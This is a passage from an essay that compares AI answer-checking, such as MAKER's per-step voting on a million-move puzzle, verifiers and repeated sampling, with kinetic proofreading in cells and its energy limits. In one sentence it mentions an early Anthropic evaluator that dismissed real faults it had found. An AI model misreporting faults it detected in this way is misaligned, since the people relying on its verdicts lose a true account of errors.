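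Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to a model for every move. Each call included the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system kept sampling answers until one led every other by *k* votes. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong votes go to a single rival, then:

*chance that a step is right = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k]*

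*model calls for s steps ≈ s × k ÷ (2p − 1)*

The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. The table applies the formulas to a 95% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Error rate per vote | Lead needed, *k* | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
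| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a billion steps would need a lead of only four votes. But this works only because the system votes on each move separately. If each call had to produce many moves, correct calls would still match, but few calls would get every move right. At a 1% error rate per move, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would take about 23,000 times as much computation.

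Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length, because it had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models they tested. When an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the model completed the puzzle without an error. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting. Because the votes on a step can run in parallel, the total time need only grow in proportion to the number of steps.

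The errors were not fully independent, however. In a pilot on 10,000 steps, two runs had no errors in common, which rules out a large share of shared errors but not a few unusually hard steps. The full run had some of these steps. One took 18 votes, although it was no harder than others by the rules of the game. In sample responses for that step, two wrong answers competed with the right one. Both came from misreading the top disk on a peg as 14 instead of 2, and both contained the same illegal move. The system counted them as different answers only because they recorded the new position differently. The right answer still won, but if the misreading had been the model's most common response, more votes would have made the mistake more likely.

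Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses past about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The first two votes had both been wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce, and discarding these answers reduced that number.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt gave the strategy, every step had one right answer, and a short program could have solved it. In a preliminary test, a more general version that also used voting to decide how to divide a problem solved every five-digit multiplication and 95% of six-digit ones. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) argues that MAKER has the structure recommended in the paper's own theory of reliable networks. The theory does not cover ordinary debate between models, whose messages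 can be "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

### The comparison as an argument

There seems to be no published comparison of language-model checking with kinetic proofreading. Meyerson and colleagues mention biology only in general terms, citing the way sexual recombination corrects errors in populations and the resistance of elephants to cancer. The comparison is easier to judge as an argument with three premises:

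1. Accuracy beyond what one test allows needs a further test.
2. The further test must not repeat the errors of the one before it.
3. Further tests consume resources.

If all three hold, greater accuracy has to come from additional tests that make different mistakes, and somebody has to pay for them.

Premise one holds for cells if "one test" means binding at equilibrium, since the difference in binding energy then sets the lowest possible error rate. The best objection is that a single step can discriminate by reaction barriers instead, as in Bennett's scheme. *Protocols for copying and proofreading in template-assisted polymerization* (2016) treats that scheme as a case in which right and wrong molecules bind equally well. A cell with such a barrier can get its error rate below the binding limit without a second test. But barriers also limit how low the error rate can go, and the cell needs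 another test to get below that limit.

The premise is weaker for AI, because training can improve the test itself. GPT-4o's single answers beat the filtered answers of weaker models, and a verifier trained on expert grades can catch errors that an earlier verifier missed. Evolution also improves enzymes, but valine remains only slightly smaller than isoleucine. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how well a model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. The premise therefore holds only for a given model, and a better one may not need the extra test.

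Premise two is true of both the cell and the AI system if it means that the second test must catch some errors that the first missed. The two tests can work the same way. The ribosome's second test helps because the thermal noise is different the second time, and MAKER's repeated prompt helps because the model's slips on easy steps are mostly random.

A second verifier whose mistakes partly overlap with the first's can still be worth having, because it catches some of what the first missed. That is a good reason not to demand full independence, but no number of repeats removes an error that every check shares. Cells have shared errors too, such as a carrier loaded with the wrong amino acid, but many of their errors come from random collisions, whereas many of a model's come from training.

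**Premise three** does not always hold, because a test can save more time than it takes, as when a DNA polymerase that has stalled on a wrong base removes it. *When proofreading improves both speed and accuracy* shows that when stalls are very long, a little proofreading always saves time if fewer than half of the added bases are wrong. With more errors, it saves time only if the length of the stalls varies enough. *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024) reports that experiments comparing hundreds of variants found the unusual pattern of speed and accuracy increasing together, and shows that simple proofreading models can produce it once they include stalls.

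MAKER's length limit does something similar. Once a model's reasoning has gone wrong, it can loop for thousands of tokens and still produce a wrong answer, so stopping it early saves tokens and removes errors. But stopping a stalled process is a special case. The polymerase still uses extra building blocks when it removes a base, and MAKER still needed three votes on steps where the first was already right. The premise still holds for total resource use once the easy savings have been made.

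### Matching the parts

A cell's template corresponds to the problem statement, but a verifier has to interpret the problem statement, whereas a polymerase is in physical contact with the template. In MAKER, the position returned at one step becomes part of the next step's problem statement, so an accepted error would be copied into every later step, much like a mutation.

The fuel-driven step in a cell corresponds to a verdict that an AI system cannot reverse. The system needs a rule that a rejected answer stays rejected and that a new one must pass every check. Anthropic's early evaluator, which dismissed real faults it had found, lacked such a rule. The comparison is loose, because the driven step in a cell comes after a molecule has passed the first test and does not itself reject anything. Enforcing the rule in software also takes almost no computation, whereas a cell must use fuel to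 make a step irreversible.

A futile cycle corresponds to a discarded sample. On the mathematics problem, Watts and Sokol's system generated 2.4 responses and collected 14.4 votes for each answer it accepted. The ribosome goes through only about 0.1 futile cycles per amino acid. More important, the ribosome draws each new carrier from the same pool, so after ten rejections its chance of getting the right carrier next is unchanged. A model that has failed ten times is probably working on a hard question, so its next attempt is more likely than average to fail. This is why too many attempts lowered the value of the results in Stroebl and colleagues' model. The standard proofreading schemes have no equivalent effect.

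A cell also loses less by discarding a correct molecule than an AI system does by discarding a correct answer, because an identical molecule will soon arrive. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts may not solve it again before it runs out of attempts.

The ribosome's first filter, which uses no energy, corresponds to a quick screen before a review that takes more computation, such as checking equations with an algebra program before a large model reads the solution. Screening saves more when more of what reaches the filter is wrong. In the model by Koslover and colleagues, the ribosome's filter saves a lot of energy because most of the carriers that reach it are wrong. Suppose that a screen removes half of all wrong answers and no right ones. It saves 40 reviews if 80 of 100 answers are wrong, but only 10 if 20 are wrong. As models improve, screening saves a smaller share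 of the reviews, although it may still catch errors that the reviewer would miss.

### Physical limits set no price in tokens

The formulas for proofreading relate error to energy. Lin (2016), in *Generalized Boltzmann distribution for systems out of equilibrium*, derives one for an enzyme that uses fuel far from equilibrium. If *C* is the energy it spends per product, *F* is the energy that drives one proofreading step, and Δ is the binding difference in units of kT, then:

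*error rate > e^(−2Δ) × C ÷ (C − F)*

An enzyme that uses twice *F* per product has an error rate at least twice the minimum. To get within 10% of the minimum, it has to use at least eleven times *F*. Lin finds that measurements of the ribosome on one pair of codons lie close to this limit at several magnesium concentrations, even as the ribosome trades accuracy for efficiency.

A language model has no equivalent of Δ, because there is no fixed energy difference between a right and a wrong answer. The formula therefore cannot be used to calculate how many tokens it would take to cut errors tenfold. Watts and Sokol had to estimate the number from approval rates on each task, and it could change with a new model or a new prompt.

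A more general limit does apply to computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A cell works fairly close to this limit, since one GTP releases about 20 kT, roughly 29 times as much.

Computer chips are much further from the limit for erasing one bit. According to its published specifications, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers while using 700 watts. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 200 million times the limit. The comparison is approximate because an operation handles more than one bit, and newer chips are more efficient, but neither difference is nearly large enough to close the gap.

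Producing one token with a model of 10 billion parameters takes roughly 20 billion operations. Even at a chip's full rated efficiency, this uses about 0.014 joules, as much energy as a cell gets from 10¹⁷ molecules of GTP. The price of another check therefore depends on the size of the model, the length of the check, and the cost of chips and electricity. Engineers can change all of these without coming near Landauer's limit.
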